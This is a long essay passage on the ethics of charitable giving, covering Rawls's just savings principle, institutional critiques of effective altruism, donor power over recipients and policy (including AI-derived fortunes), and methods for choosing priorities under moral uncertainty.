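Some possible futures might also be much worse than death. Rethink Priorities compares a person whose risk of being tortured for 50 years and then killed could fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 with another whose risk of dying could fall from 0.2 to 0.1. It accepts that the first person might have the stronger claim, although their risk falls by only a thousandth as much. It still doubts that preventing such futures should come before bednets, because those futures require an unlikely combination of events. It also thinks a donor could hardly justify putting bednets second to a child about to catch malaria.

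### What Rawls's just savings principle requires

Rawls asked how much a society should save for future generations. In *A Theory of Justice*, people in the original position don't know which generation they belong to, but they know they all belong to the same one. If they cared only about themselves, they could decide to save nothing, since they can't change what earlier generations did. Rawls at first assumed they would care about their children and grandchildren. He later asked them instead to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

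Rawls called the result the just savings principle. Each generation must preserve the just institutions and culture it inherited and set aside a fair amount of capital for those who follow. This can mean investing in factories, knowledge or education. Poor societies should save at a lower rate than rich ones because saving is harder for them. Once a society has secure and just institutions, it may stop adding to its wealth, as long as it maintains those institutions.

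The just savings principle limits the difference principle, which Rawls did not apply between generations. Later people can't improve the lives of earlier ones. If the earliest generation was also the poorest, giving priority to the worst off would forbid it to save at all, and later generations might never have the resources to establish just institutions.

Like Greaves and MacAskill, Rawls thought that a person doesn't matter less because they live later. But he also thought utilitarianism could demand too much of poor generations for the sake of richer ones. Suppose that each person in a just society could give up 10 units of wellbeing so that each person in the next 100 generations would gain 1. If the population stays the same, a utilitarian would require the sacrifice, because later people would gain 100 units in total for every 10 given up. Rawls would require it only if the society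 needed the savings to establish or preserve just institutions.

The principle has some implications for human extinction, though Rawls did not design it to address that subject. A society that ignored a serious danger of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would fail to preserve its institutions for the next generation, so societies have a duty to take reasonable precautions. The duty doesn't become stronger because trillions of people might live later, since the principle covers what each generation owes its successors, not how many successors there should be. The duty falls on whole societies, which can meet it through taxes, laws and public investment.

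## Rawlsian justice, institutions and the power of donors

Rawls assigned the duty to save for later generations to whole societies, and he treated most questions of justice the same way. His two principles apply to a society's major institutions, which he called its basic structure, and not to private giving. Many critics of effective altruism also focus on institutions, because they think bad institutions cause extreme poverty and that handing out bednets cannot fix those institutions.

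### Why Rawls starts with institutions

Institutions shape people's prospects from birth and also determine much of who owns what. Aristotle thought people act unjustly when they seize someone else's property or deny others what is due to them. Rawls accepts this, but points out that what is due to a person usually depends on laws and other social rules. A landowner who pays every debt on time can therefore still hold an unfair share if the property laws are unjust.

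Rawls later gave another reason for applying principles of justice to a society's main institutions, which he called its basic structure. Honest dealings between individuals can add up to an unfair result that none of them intended or could have foreseen. For example, a century of fair sales and bequests might leave most of a country's farmland with a few families. Tax and inheritance laws can correct this, but individual buyers and sellers can't. If the basic structure is just, people can pursue their own aims within its rules without checking how each purchase affects the worst off.

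Individuals still have natural duties, which for Rawls include a duty of justice as well as a duty of mutual aid. Under the duty of justice, people must support and comply with just institutions that apply to them, and help bring about just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when they can do so without sacrificing too much. Rawls wrote little about how to carry out the second part, because he mostly studied what a just society would be like if everyone complied with its rules, though he admitted that problems of injustice are "the pressing and urgent matters".

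Valentini (2021) writes in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* that many philosophers use the natural duty of justice as a "normative bridge" from principles for institutions to the responsibilities of individuals in an unjust world. She argues that the duty becomes less demanding as more people fail to comply with justice, and that most of what individuals owe others then comes from duties of beneficence. A lone reformer usually has to sacrifice more to achieve anything than one with many allies, and the duty doesn't require people to sacrifice too much. So a donor who follows Rawls has one duty to help people in need and another to promote just institutions, and Rawls doesn't say how to divide money between them.

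### Rawls, Beitz and Pogge on poverty abroad

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls extended his theory to relations between societies. He thought that liberal peoples, and "decent" peoples that are not liberal but respect basic human rights, have a duty of assistance to burdened societies. Burdened societies lack the political culture, skills or resources to sustain just or decent institutions.

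The aim of Rawls's duty of assistance is to enable a society to manage its own affairs through just or decent institutions. Once a society can do so, the duty ends, even if the society is still much poorer than others. Rawls imagines two such countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, but Rawls sees no reason to tax it for the benefit of the second.

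In *Global justice without end?*, Tasioulas accepts that the duty should have a target and a cut-off but thinks Rawls sets them too low. A society can count as decent by Rawls's standards while many of its people lack an adequate standard of living.

Other philosophers thought Rawls should have applied his original principles from *A Theory of Justice* to the whole world. Charles Beitz made the best-known case in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Rawls had argued that nobody deserves to be born with more talent or into a richer family. Beitz replied that nobody deserves to be born in a country with more natural resources either, so people who didn't know their nationality would agree to share the benefits of those resources. He also argued that trade and investment had joined countries in a single system of cooperation, which should therefore follow a global difference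 principle. Under this principle, inequalities between Norwegians and Nigerians, for example, would be just only if they benefited the worst-off people in the world as much as possible.

Rawls thought a country's political culture mattered far more to its wealth than its resources did. This is a fair reply to the argument about oilfields, because many resource-rich countries are poor. It doesn't answer the argument about trade, since even a well-governed country has to sell its goods under rules that richer countries largely wrote.

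Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the poor, rather than merely failing to help them, by imposing a global order that predictably causes severe poverty. Under current practice, whoever controls a country can legally sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards people who seize power by force and helps them pay for the soldiers who keep them there. Patent rules also raise the price of medicines. Pogge estimates that reformable features of global institutions cost the poor nearly $1 trillion a year. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist’s Political Problem*, compares that figure with the $64 billion in private philanthropy that flowed from rich to developing countries in 2014.

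Critics of Pogge point out that extreme poverty has fallen sharply under this global order. Pogge can accept this, because he compares the present rules with feasible alternatives under which fewer people would be poor, not with the past. His conclusion therefore depends on estimates of what would happen under rules that nobody has tried.

The three philosophers were writing mainly about what societies owe, but their views suggest different priorities for a donor.

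| | When the duty ends | What a donor might fund |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | When a society can sustain just or decent institutions | Training for officials, courts and human rights groups in burdened societies |
| Beitz | When global inequalities benefit the worst off as much as possible | Campaigns for global redistribution and fairer trade |
| Pogge | When global rules no longer cause avoidable severe poverty and the rich have compensated its victims | Campaigns against buying resources from dictators; new ways to pay for medicines; compensation |

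Pogge proposes a Health Impact Fund for medicines. If drug companies sold their products cheaply, the fund would pay them according to how much those products improved health.

None of these views rules out buying bednets. Someone who follows Rawls can buy them as mutual aid, including for people in a poor but decently governed country, where the duty of assistance has ended. Pogge's view allows them as part of what the rich owe in compensation. Pogge sharply criticised Singer's approach to poverty, but Singer later cited Pogge as a supporter of effective altruism.

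### The institutional critique, premise by premise

The institutional critique of effective altruism draws on these ideas, although many of its proponents don't follow Rawls. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Extreme poverty persists mainly because of bad institutions, both within poor countries and internationally.
2. The charities that effective altruists favour relieve the effects of those institutions without changing them.
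3. Changing the institutions would do much more good than relieving their effects.
4. So effective altruists have the wrong priorities, and should put their money into changing institutions.

The first premise has considerable support among development scholars. Lechterman notes that the World Health Organization certified Paraguay as free of malaria in 2018 and credited government policy. In one Japanese prefecture, a campaign by local governments eliminated schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, after some 400 years of infections. Good government clearly helps, though it may not be enough everywhere, because climate and local mosquitoes affect how hard malaria is to eliminate.

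The second premise is true of bednets, which don't create a health ministry or a tax system. Like Deaton, Lechterman worries that free services from abroad take pressure off governments, and he adds that they can draw skilled staff away from public agencies. In 2016 GiveWell admitted that it had "little sense" of how far one of its top charities displaced government spending. It now adjusts its estimates for this displacement, but not for the effect on politics. If voters stop demanding a malaria programme because foreigners supply one, the damage may appear years later and in other public services.

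To support the third premise, Lechterman cites China's agricultural reforms, which economists credit with helping to lift 800 million people out of poverty since the early 1980s. Randomised trials can't measure the effects of such reforms, because researchers can't assign countries to different property laws. Lechterman thinks effective altruists' preference for trials therefore biases them towards small projects, even though a small chance of an enormous gain can have a higher expected value.

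But foreign donors didn't bring about China's reforms, so the size of the gain doesn't show what a donation can achieve. The critics' conclusion also depends on donors' money making institutional change sufficiently more likely. Yet the critique draws partly on the philosopher Mathias Risse's view that the conditions for development have to emerge from within a society, so outsiders can often offer only analysis, training and technical advice. If he is right, there may be little useful reform for foreign donors to fund.

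### Berkey's reply

Berkey (2017) argues in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism. Like Chappell, he thinks effective altruists already have reason to support a reform campaign if it would do more good than bednets. If it would do less good, the critics have to explain why people should go without help for a campaign that will probably fail. A Knowledge at Wharton interview with Berkey compares the situation to that of a battlefield doctor, who should treat a wounded soldier and not just protest against the war.

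A critic could answer that justice gives us a very strong reason to support reform even when the chance of success is minimal. Berkey thinks this is implausible because our reasons to join an effort normally get weaker as its prospects get worse. He adds that global reforms take so long that they would mostly help people other than today's poor. Critics therefore can't say that respect for today's poor requires donors to fund reform instead of helping them.

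Berkey also accepts that effective altruists should take unlikely reforms seriously. Many of them fund work to prevent extinction because the possible benefit is enormous, even though the chance of success is low. The same is true of some political campaigns, so anyone who accepts this reasoning for extinction can't dismiss political reform just because it is unlikely to succeed.

His reply defends the movement's principles but not its choices. Broi (2019) therefore suggests that critics should examine the movement's methods instead of attacking its principles. One such method is to assume diminishing returns, meaning that the first million dollars spent on a problem does more good than the tenth. This makes sense for bednets, because funders can start where malaria is worst. But a political campaign may achieve almost nothing until it is large enough to win.

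### Freiman's lifeguard

In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) defends individual action with a variation on Singer's pond example. Hundreds of children are drowning in a huge lake, and the townspeople are building a fence around it. You can help build the fence or be a lifeguard. The fence will either have enough builders without you or too few even with you, but as a lifeguard you would save several children. Freiman concludes that you should spend all your volunteering time as a lifeguard, though he doesn't say how much time you should volunteer.

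Some critics ask what would happen if everyone reasoned like this. Freiman answers that we would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon instead of a farmer, but that this is no objection to becoming a neurosurgeon, because what a person should do depends partly on what others are already doing.

Freiman's conclusion about the lake follows because he stipulates that one more builder makes no difference. In politics, people rarely know this. Suppose the fence would save 500 children and there is a 1 in 50 chance that your help will decide whether the town finishes it. Building then saves ten children in expectation, which could easily be more than you would save as a lifeguard. Freiman accepts that contributing to reform is sometimes the most good an individual can do, so the disagreement is about how often this happens. He thinks critics should show that anti-capitalist campaigning would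 have done more good than the $2 billion in donations that he says GiveWell will use to save over 200,000 lives. That is a reasonable demand of people who want revolution, but a weaker answer to people who propose a specific change in patent law.

Freiman suggests a way for donors to act together when a campaign needs many gifts to succeed. Each donor pledges $5,000, and the campaign gets the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If pledges fall short, each donor gets the $5,000 back plus a $200 bonus, so nobody loses by pledging. An organiser who fell one pledge short would owe 1,999 donors almost $400,000 in bonuses. Organisers would also need to know roughly how much money it takes to win, which political campaigns seldom know.

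Freiman's argument also applies better to small donors than to the movement as a whole. Coefficient Giving can pay for a whole campaign without waiting for thousands of others to join. Freiman also limits his argument to beneficence and leaves aside duties not to be complicit in injustice. If Pogge is right that rich countries harm the poor, their citizens have such a duty, and rescuing other people doesn't fulfill it.

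### Whether advocacy avoids the problem

Lechterman thinks the institutional critique is stronger than effective altruists admit, but he doubts that political advocacy is a simple alternative. Singer's example of successful advocacy is an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend some of its oil revenue on small farmers. Singer estimated a return of 580% in one year by comparing the campaign's cost with the increase in spending on agriculture. Lechterman objects that this estimate leaves out the decades in which Oxfam built the reputation and local partnerships that made success possible. A later government could also reverse the policy.

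The political scientist Steven Teles found a similar pattern in the United States. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, liberal funders focused on measurable results, while conservative funders supported organisations for the long term and put up with losses. Teles thinks this partly explains why the conservative movement became so influential. If he is right, donors who rank political campaigns by results per dollar will tend to choose small, quick victories over the larger changes that the critics want.

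Well-meant reforms can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. Rubenstein's *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (2016) cites an American law requiring companies to show that minerals from conflict-prone parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo are not "conflict minerals". Activists from both countries have argued that the law did little to reduce the fighting and made life much worse for miners and their families. Rubenstein thinks political advocacy by outsiders can be illegitimate meddling even when they want to empower marginalised people. She thinks effective altruists need to pay closer attention to power and injustice, though doing so might still lead them to conclude that outsiders should stick to treating symptoms.

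### Power over recipients

Relational egalitarians think equality is mainly about how people treat one another and who has power over whom. Telic egalitarians would have no complaint if everyone were equally well off, but relational egalitarians would still object if some people had to obey others.

Lechterman explains the concern with the example of a slave whose owner is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. Similarly, a community that depends on a foreign charity may get everything it needs but have no say in what the charity provides or when it leaves. A family keeps its bednet whatever the donor does next, but nets wear out within a few years, and the family may then depend on the donor for a new one.

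The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings has raised a related concern about paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Berkey accepts that this concern gives donors some reason to prefer charities that give people cash. Lechterman thinks cash solves only part of the problem, since foreigners who start a large cash programme without any democratic decision still bypass the local community.

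Lechterman cites a World Bank survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries as evidence that poor people care about power too. Many described powerlessness, shame and humiliation as worse than physical hardship. He infers that many would accept a shorter and less comfortable life to escape some kinds of domination. This inference goes further than the evidence he describes, because the respondents resented local authorities, not foreign charities.

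GiveWell's survey in Kenya and Ghana partly answers Rubenstein's complaint that effective altruists learn not to listen to the people they want to help. But GiveWell later based the weights it gives to lives at different ages mainly on the views of its largest donors. Rich people therefore had a large influence on how much a newborn's life counts compared with a forty-year-old's, in countries where few of them live. The weights may still be reasonable, but the people affected had no way to challenge them.

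### Power over public policy

Rawls's first principle supports relational egalitarians on politics. He thought equal political liberties must have "fair value", meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly the same chance of influencing government whatever their wealth. Because the basic liberties take priority over the difference principle, a donor can't justify buying political influence by pointing out that the resulting policy helps the poor. A utilitarian could accept that justification if the benefits were large enough.

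The political scientist Rob Reich asks how large foundations can be compatible with democracy. Their founders can choose public goals without standing for election or facing competitors, and in the United States they get a tax deduction for doing so. He argues that foundations can be legitimate if they try out social programmes that governments might not risk, then submit them for public approval.

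Lechterman's account of American school reform provides a test. In the late 1990s several large foundations, most prominently those of Bill and Melinda Gates, Eli and Edythe Broad, and the Walton family, concluded that state schools would improve with more choice, more competition and evaluation by results. For nearly two decades they funded advocacy groups, helped elect sympathetic officials, gave conditional grants to schools short of money and created parallel school systems. Surveys found that ordinary Americans were much less likely than wealthy ones to support such market-oriented reforms.

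By Reich's standard, setting up experimental schools was legitimate, because voters could see the results and decide whether they wanted more such schools. Conditional grants are more doubtful, since a school that can't pay its teachers is hardly free to refuse. Helping to elect the officials who would judge the experiment does not meet the standard, because the foundations were influencing the public approval they were supposed to seek.

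The case is limited evidence against effective altruism because these foundations were not part of the movement, although Lechterman notes that the Gates foundation often uses similar methods. He may also understate the power of their opponents, since teachers' unions are major political spenders too. But the objection doesn't depend on whether the reforms improved schools, because a few families would still have had far more influence than other citizens over how to educate other people's children.

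### The new AI money

In 2026 critics applied the same objection to fortunes from artificial intelligence. Anthropic's seven founders will decide where to give the money they have pledged, which is worth about $112 billion at the flotation price. That is nearly twice all the private philanthropy that flowed from rich to developing countries in 2014.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, examines where the movement's money goes. Of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Davis argues that much of the AI money pays for conferences, fellowships and research posts for people already in the movement. He also thinks AI safety no longer counts as neglected by the movement's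 own standard, now that investors value Anthropic so highly.

That valuation reflects the profits investors expect from building AI, so it doesn't show that research on AI's dangers has enough money. It is also normal for a research grant to pay researchers. The more serious problem is that few outsiders can tell whether the money is well spent. Researchers can count how many children sleep under mosquito nets, and a government can refuse to let a charity distribute them. The people AI safety research is meant to protect include almost everyone alive, and they have no comparable way to check the results or refuse the help.

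Gyauch-Lewis makes the harsher charge that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. This claim about motives is hard to prove, and the relational objection doesn't depend on it, because a sincere donor with $10 billion has as much power as a cynical one. Donors who got rich from AI do have a conflict of interest when they fund work on AI policy, which they don't have when they fund bednets. If Anthropic's founders funded groups that advise governments on AI, they would be paying for advice on how to regulate the company that made them rich.

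### Whether it would be better not to give

Defenders of large donations can reply that refusing to give leaves the same inequality and helps no one. A billionaire who keeps the money also keeps the power that comes with it, and may spend the money on lobbying for lower taxes. Freiman quotes the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it "would be grotesque" for a rich man to refuse to help the poor on the grounds that he deplores the system rather than their poverty.

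This is a convincing answer to anyone who concludes that the rich should keep their money. Relational egalitarians don't have to conclude that, because a donor can give away both money and some control over how it is used. Giving to a fund that recipients help to run, or giving unconditional cash to people in poverty, would reduce both the donor's wealth and the donor's influence. The defenders compare giving with keeping, so they provide no reason to prefer gifts that the donor controls.

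Lechterman suggests several ways for donors to reduce their power:

- They could treat aid programmes as temporary demonstrations and hand them over to local authorities if the people affected approve.
- They could help poor people organise and speak for themselves, although foreign money can make a local movement look less legitimate.
- They could limit their own campaigning to opposing other powerful outsiders, such as tobacco companies that market cigarettes in poor countries.

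The last suggestion would allow a donor to support campaigns against dictators' oil sales if oil companies were already lobbying to protect those sales. A donor's plan to redesign another country's schools would be harder to justify.

Sharing control of a life-saving programme may mean that it saves fewer lives. If a donor with $1 million for mosquito nets in Nigeria spent 5% of it on involving local people in choosing and running the programme, the remaining money would avert about eight fewer deaths than the full sum, on GiveWell's simplified figures, unless local involvement made the programme work better. Relational egalitarians have to decide whether a say in the programme is worth that many lives. A donor who takes their objection seriously could start by asking the people who would use the nets.

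## Choosing priorities when moral theories disagree

A donor who knows exactly what $5,500 would achieve may still not know where to give it, because they are unsure whether tiny chances of helping trillions of people can outweigh one child's claim to help. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how people should act when they have such doubts.

### Averaging over theories

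MacAskill and colleagues reject the rule of acting on whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true. In their example, Susan has three ways to use a medicine, and she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. The first option is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and the second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. They think Susan should choose the third, even though she is certain it isn't the best, because each of the others risks a grave wrong.

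Their own rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. A person's credence in a theory is how likely they think it is to be true, from 0 to 1. If someone has credences *p*₁ to *pₙ* in *n* theories, and option A has choiceworthiness *c*₁ to *cₙ* on them, its expected choiceworthiness is

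*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *pₙcₙ*.

This approach treats doubts about morality like doubts about facts. Suppose Sophie is unsure whether chickens count as persons, and can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat one.

The rule sometimes makes utilitarians act less like utilitarians. Under it, a person who is fairly sure that equal benefits matter equally should still give some extra weight to the badly off, since prioritarians and egalitarians might be right and almost nobody thinks benefits matter more when they go to the well-off. But the rule can also make a person's decisions depend mainly on a theory they think is probably false.

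### How a 10% credence can decide everything

Suppose a donor has 90% credence in contractualism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Bednets are 1 unit better than research on preventing extinction under contractualism, but the research is 10,000 units better under total utilitarianism.

| Option | Contractualism (90%) | Total utilitarianism (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
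| Research | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The rule favours the research over bednets by more than a thousand to one. It would favour bednets only if the donor were more than 99.99% sure of contractualism.

Very high stakes can also work against utilitarianism. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If the lie is infinitely wrong on that theory, the rule forbids it. In practice, Doug would also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and then the rule would give no answer.

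MacAskill and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, since there is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. The problem is still just as serious for a donor, even though ordinary decision theory shares it, because comparisons between present and future people regularly involve enormous stakes.

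### Whether stakes can be compared

The figure of 10,000 depends on a unit of choiceworthiness meaning the same thing in both theories. That unit might be the value of saving one child, for example, but nothing in contractualism or utilitarianism requires the two theories to give saving a child the same value while they differ on everything else.

The difficulty arises even for very similar theories. In the Two Villages example, dividing the money produced 10 fewer units of wellbeing than concentrating it, but a prioritarian who used square roots preferred to divide it. Suppose a donor has 70% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in this prioritarianism. If both theories assign the same value to a small benefit to someone at level 4, the prioritarian advantage of dividing the money is about 21 units. Weighting by credence gives 6.4 units for dividing and 7 for concentrating, which favors concentrating.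 If the theories instead assign the same value to a small benefit at level 8, the prioritarian advantage is about 30 units, and the weighted figures favor dividing, 9 to 7. MacAskill and colleagues accept that there seems to be no principled way to choose between such scales.

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a more extreme example. Someone is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, this person should increase the population unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure that the average is what matters.

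MacAskill and colleagues still think many comparisons are possible. For example, two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can agree on the value of saving a human life. For theories that can't be compared, they recommend rescaling each theory's numbers so that they have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. If bednets and research are the donor's only options, rescaling makes the gap between the two options equally large on both theories, and bednets win by 0.9 to 0.1. So the donor's choice depends on whether contractualism and utilitarianism are comparable, which is much harder to settle than how likely each is to be true.

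### Whether contractualism fits the method

Some contractualists may say which acts are wrong without saying how wrong they are. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues score each option by how many alternatives it beats. With two options, bednets would again win by 90% to 10%.

Limited aggregation can be harder to include. Someone who holds that view might accept every step in Norcross's chain from one death to ten billion headaches, but still choose to prevent the death rather than the headaches. Those choices form a cycle, so no fixed set of numbers can represent them. The main kinds of theory that MacAskill and colleagues consider all rank options without cycles.

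Contractualists also have a more basic reason to object to the table. The 10,000 units come from adding up tiny benefits to vast numbers of people, and the donor is 90% sure that such a sum can't outweigh a child's claim. A defender of the rule can reply that a 10% chance of a disaster is worth taking seriously. That is a good reply if both theories measure disasters on the same scale, but contractualists can deny that they do.

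### Letting theories bargain

Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what to do. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) make part of this idea precise with the Nash solution, a standard way of predicting or recommending a bargain. It selects the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains over what they would get if talks failed.

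Suppose the donor's two theories bargain over a budget, each values only its own project, and no money is spent if they disagree. If a share *x* goes to bednets, the bargain maximises

*x*^0.9 × (10,000 × (1 − *x*))^0.1.

The answer is *x* = 0.9, so bednets get 90% of the money. The 10,000 makes no difference, because it multiplies the score of every possible deal by the same amount. This removes the problem of enormous stakes, but some people will think the size of the stakes should make some difference. It seems odd that the delegates would agree to the same split whether ten billion lives might depend on the research or only ten.

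In an earlier version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, they leave open whether bargaining is better than a form of that rule that first rescales the theories.

A simpler proposal gives each theory its own share of the donor's resources. In an example from Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health would give 60% of her donations to health charities. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which the theories' representatives can also bargain with their shares. Dividing resources works well for money but not for choices that can't be split, such as a lifeguard's choice of whom to rescue when she can reach only one rock.

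### What a simulated parliament recommends

Rethink Priorities built an online tool that lets users fill a moral parliament with worldviews and choose how it makes decisions. Each worldview has settings for whose interests count, whether future people matter as much as present ones, what makes outcomes good and how much risk to accept. Users can adjust these settings and the features of 19 imaginary projects.

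The researchers used answers to the 2019 effective altruism survey to set the mix of delegates in one parliament, so about two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They then presented the parliament with nine projects, three each on global health, animals and global catastrophes.

| How the parliament decides | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Follow the worldview with the most credence | Preventing catastrophes |
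| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining, or a budget for each worldview | The widest spread of causes |

The delegates were the same every time, so these differences come entirely from the decision method. The method also determines how a change in credences affects spending. If each worldview has a budget proportional to its credence, moving ten percentage points of credence from one worldview to another moves a tenth of the total money with it. If the parliament follows only the most credible worldview, the same change has no effect unless it makes a different worldview the most credible, in which case it can redirect all the money.

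Factual assumptions can matter just as much. The researchers raised the assumed value of success in a hypothetical campaign against existential threats tenfold. In a parliament that represented every worldview equally, Nash bargaining and maximising expected choiceworthiness then favoured the campaign, but approval voting still did not. People who care only about those already alive, for instance, valued it no more than before.

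The tool is more useful for studying how the methods behave than for deciding where to give, because its designers had to choose the numbers for each worldview and often struggled to agree on them. They also warn that deontological views may not fit the tool, since deontologists might care about which acts are permissible rather than how much value each produces.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

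The movement's largest funder splits its budget without using any of these formulas. In 2018, under its former name, Open Philanthropy expected that measuring every grant in the same unit, such as people helped per dollar, would put nearly all its money behind one worldview. It planned to divide the money into "buckets" instead. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews:

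- global health and wellbeing, which looks for measurable gains, often for very poor people;
- global catastrophic risk;
- scientific and technological progress;
- an animal-inclusive view.

One argument for splitting is that returns diminish, so after a point the next dollar does more good elsewhere. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness can accept this. But in the donor's example, research would have to become more than a thousand times less effective before bednets overtook it. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the argument is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly better than the rest.

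It therefore relies mainly on the claim that the worldviews have no shared scale. It allocates money without a precise formula, based on how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It presents this as a policy for very large budgets and thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area, so a donor with $5,500 doesn't have to split it four ways.

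The policy is difficult to apply consistently. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes an effort to make the last dollar do equal good within causes and "sometimes across" them. Equalising returns across worldviews requires a shared scale, but the policy statement expresses doubt that one exists. Berger also says the organisation still faces decisions in which more money for one worldview means less for another.

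Coefficient Giving's funding for GiveWell shows how the balance can shift without anyone changing their moral views. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving expected the $175 million to be a little over 10% of its giving for the year. Seven months later, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced more than five times as much. If the rest of its spending had stayed as planned, GiveWell's share would have risen to about 40%. Coefficient Giving made the increase mainly because it now expected much more money for global health in future years, from its own largest donor and from others.

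Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, disagree about whether worldview diversification gave them a further reason. Berger sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants, while Reid thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for that value.

### Pluralism about what?

Coefficient Giving's four worldviews differ over who counts, how far ahead to look and how change happens. None of them is defined by fairness, rights or a refusal to add up small benefits. A contractualist could support much of its global health spending, but might divide it differently. Through GiveWell, Coefficient Giving has funded both iron-fortified flour in India, which should reach about 30 million people a year at $0.17 each, and antibiotics for infants in Burkina Faso, a treatment that cut child mortality by about 14% in a large trial. Someone who refused to add up small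 benefits would put the infants first, unless the flour prevented enough cases of severe anaemia.

One reason to include such views is that a movement can be wrong about moral theory. Consequentialism is much more common among members than among philosophers. If that is due more to who joined than to the strength of the arguments, members are probably too confident in it. A forum post, *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, raises the concern that when so much money is allocated using one way of thinking, a single philosophical mistake can affect the whole system. GiveWell's values for lives at different ages, which draw heavily on its donors' opinions, could be such a mistake.

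Another forum post, *EA worldviews need rethinking*, leaves out views on which benefits to other children could never outweigh the duty to save one child, because its author doubts that anyone can make them coherent. Horton's objections to limited aggregation give that doubt some support. They justify lowering one's credence in such views, but hardly to zero, since simply adding up benefits also leads to conclusions that most people find unacceptable.

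Pluralism can lose a lot of value by the standards of the theory a funder finds most plausible. If bednets are the best option under that theory, moving $100 million from them to something with no value under it means about 23,000 more deaths, at GiveWell's estimate of $4,300 per life saved. Gabriel proposes separate rankings for people with different values, which would avoid some of this loss because no donor would have to fund projects they thought worthless.

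Adding a contractualist bucket wouldn't fully satisfy contractualists, because a portfolio still treats their theory as one more measure of how much good the money does. Rethink Priorities suggests that if contractualists should maximise anything, it is something like the number of relevant claims met per dollar, weighted by strength. But Scanlon's theory requires that you can justify your choice to each person it affects. Suppose the donor with 90% credence in contractualism has $55,000 and spends a tenth of it on extinction research. That $5,500 could have saved about one child. The donor could tell the child's parents that contractualism might be false, but if it is true, that doubt doesn't weaken the child's claim.

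The donor can fairly answer that they don't know whether contractualism is true, and that ignoring the other 10% would mean acting as if they did. They could also follow Scanlon in applying contractualism only to what people owe one another. They would first give as much as it requires to the people with the strongest claims, then use any further donations to do the most good by utilitarian standards. How they divided their donations would then depend on how much people owe to strangers, not on their credence in each theory.
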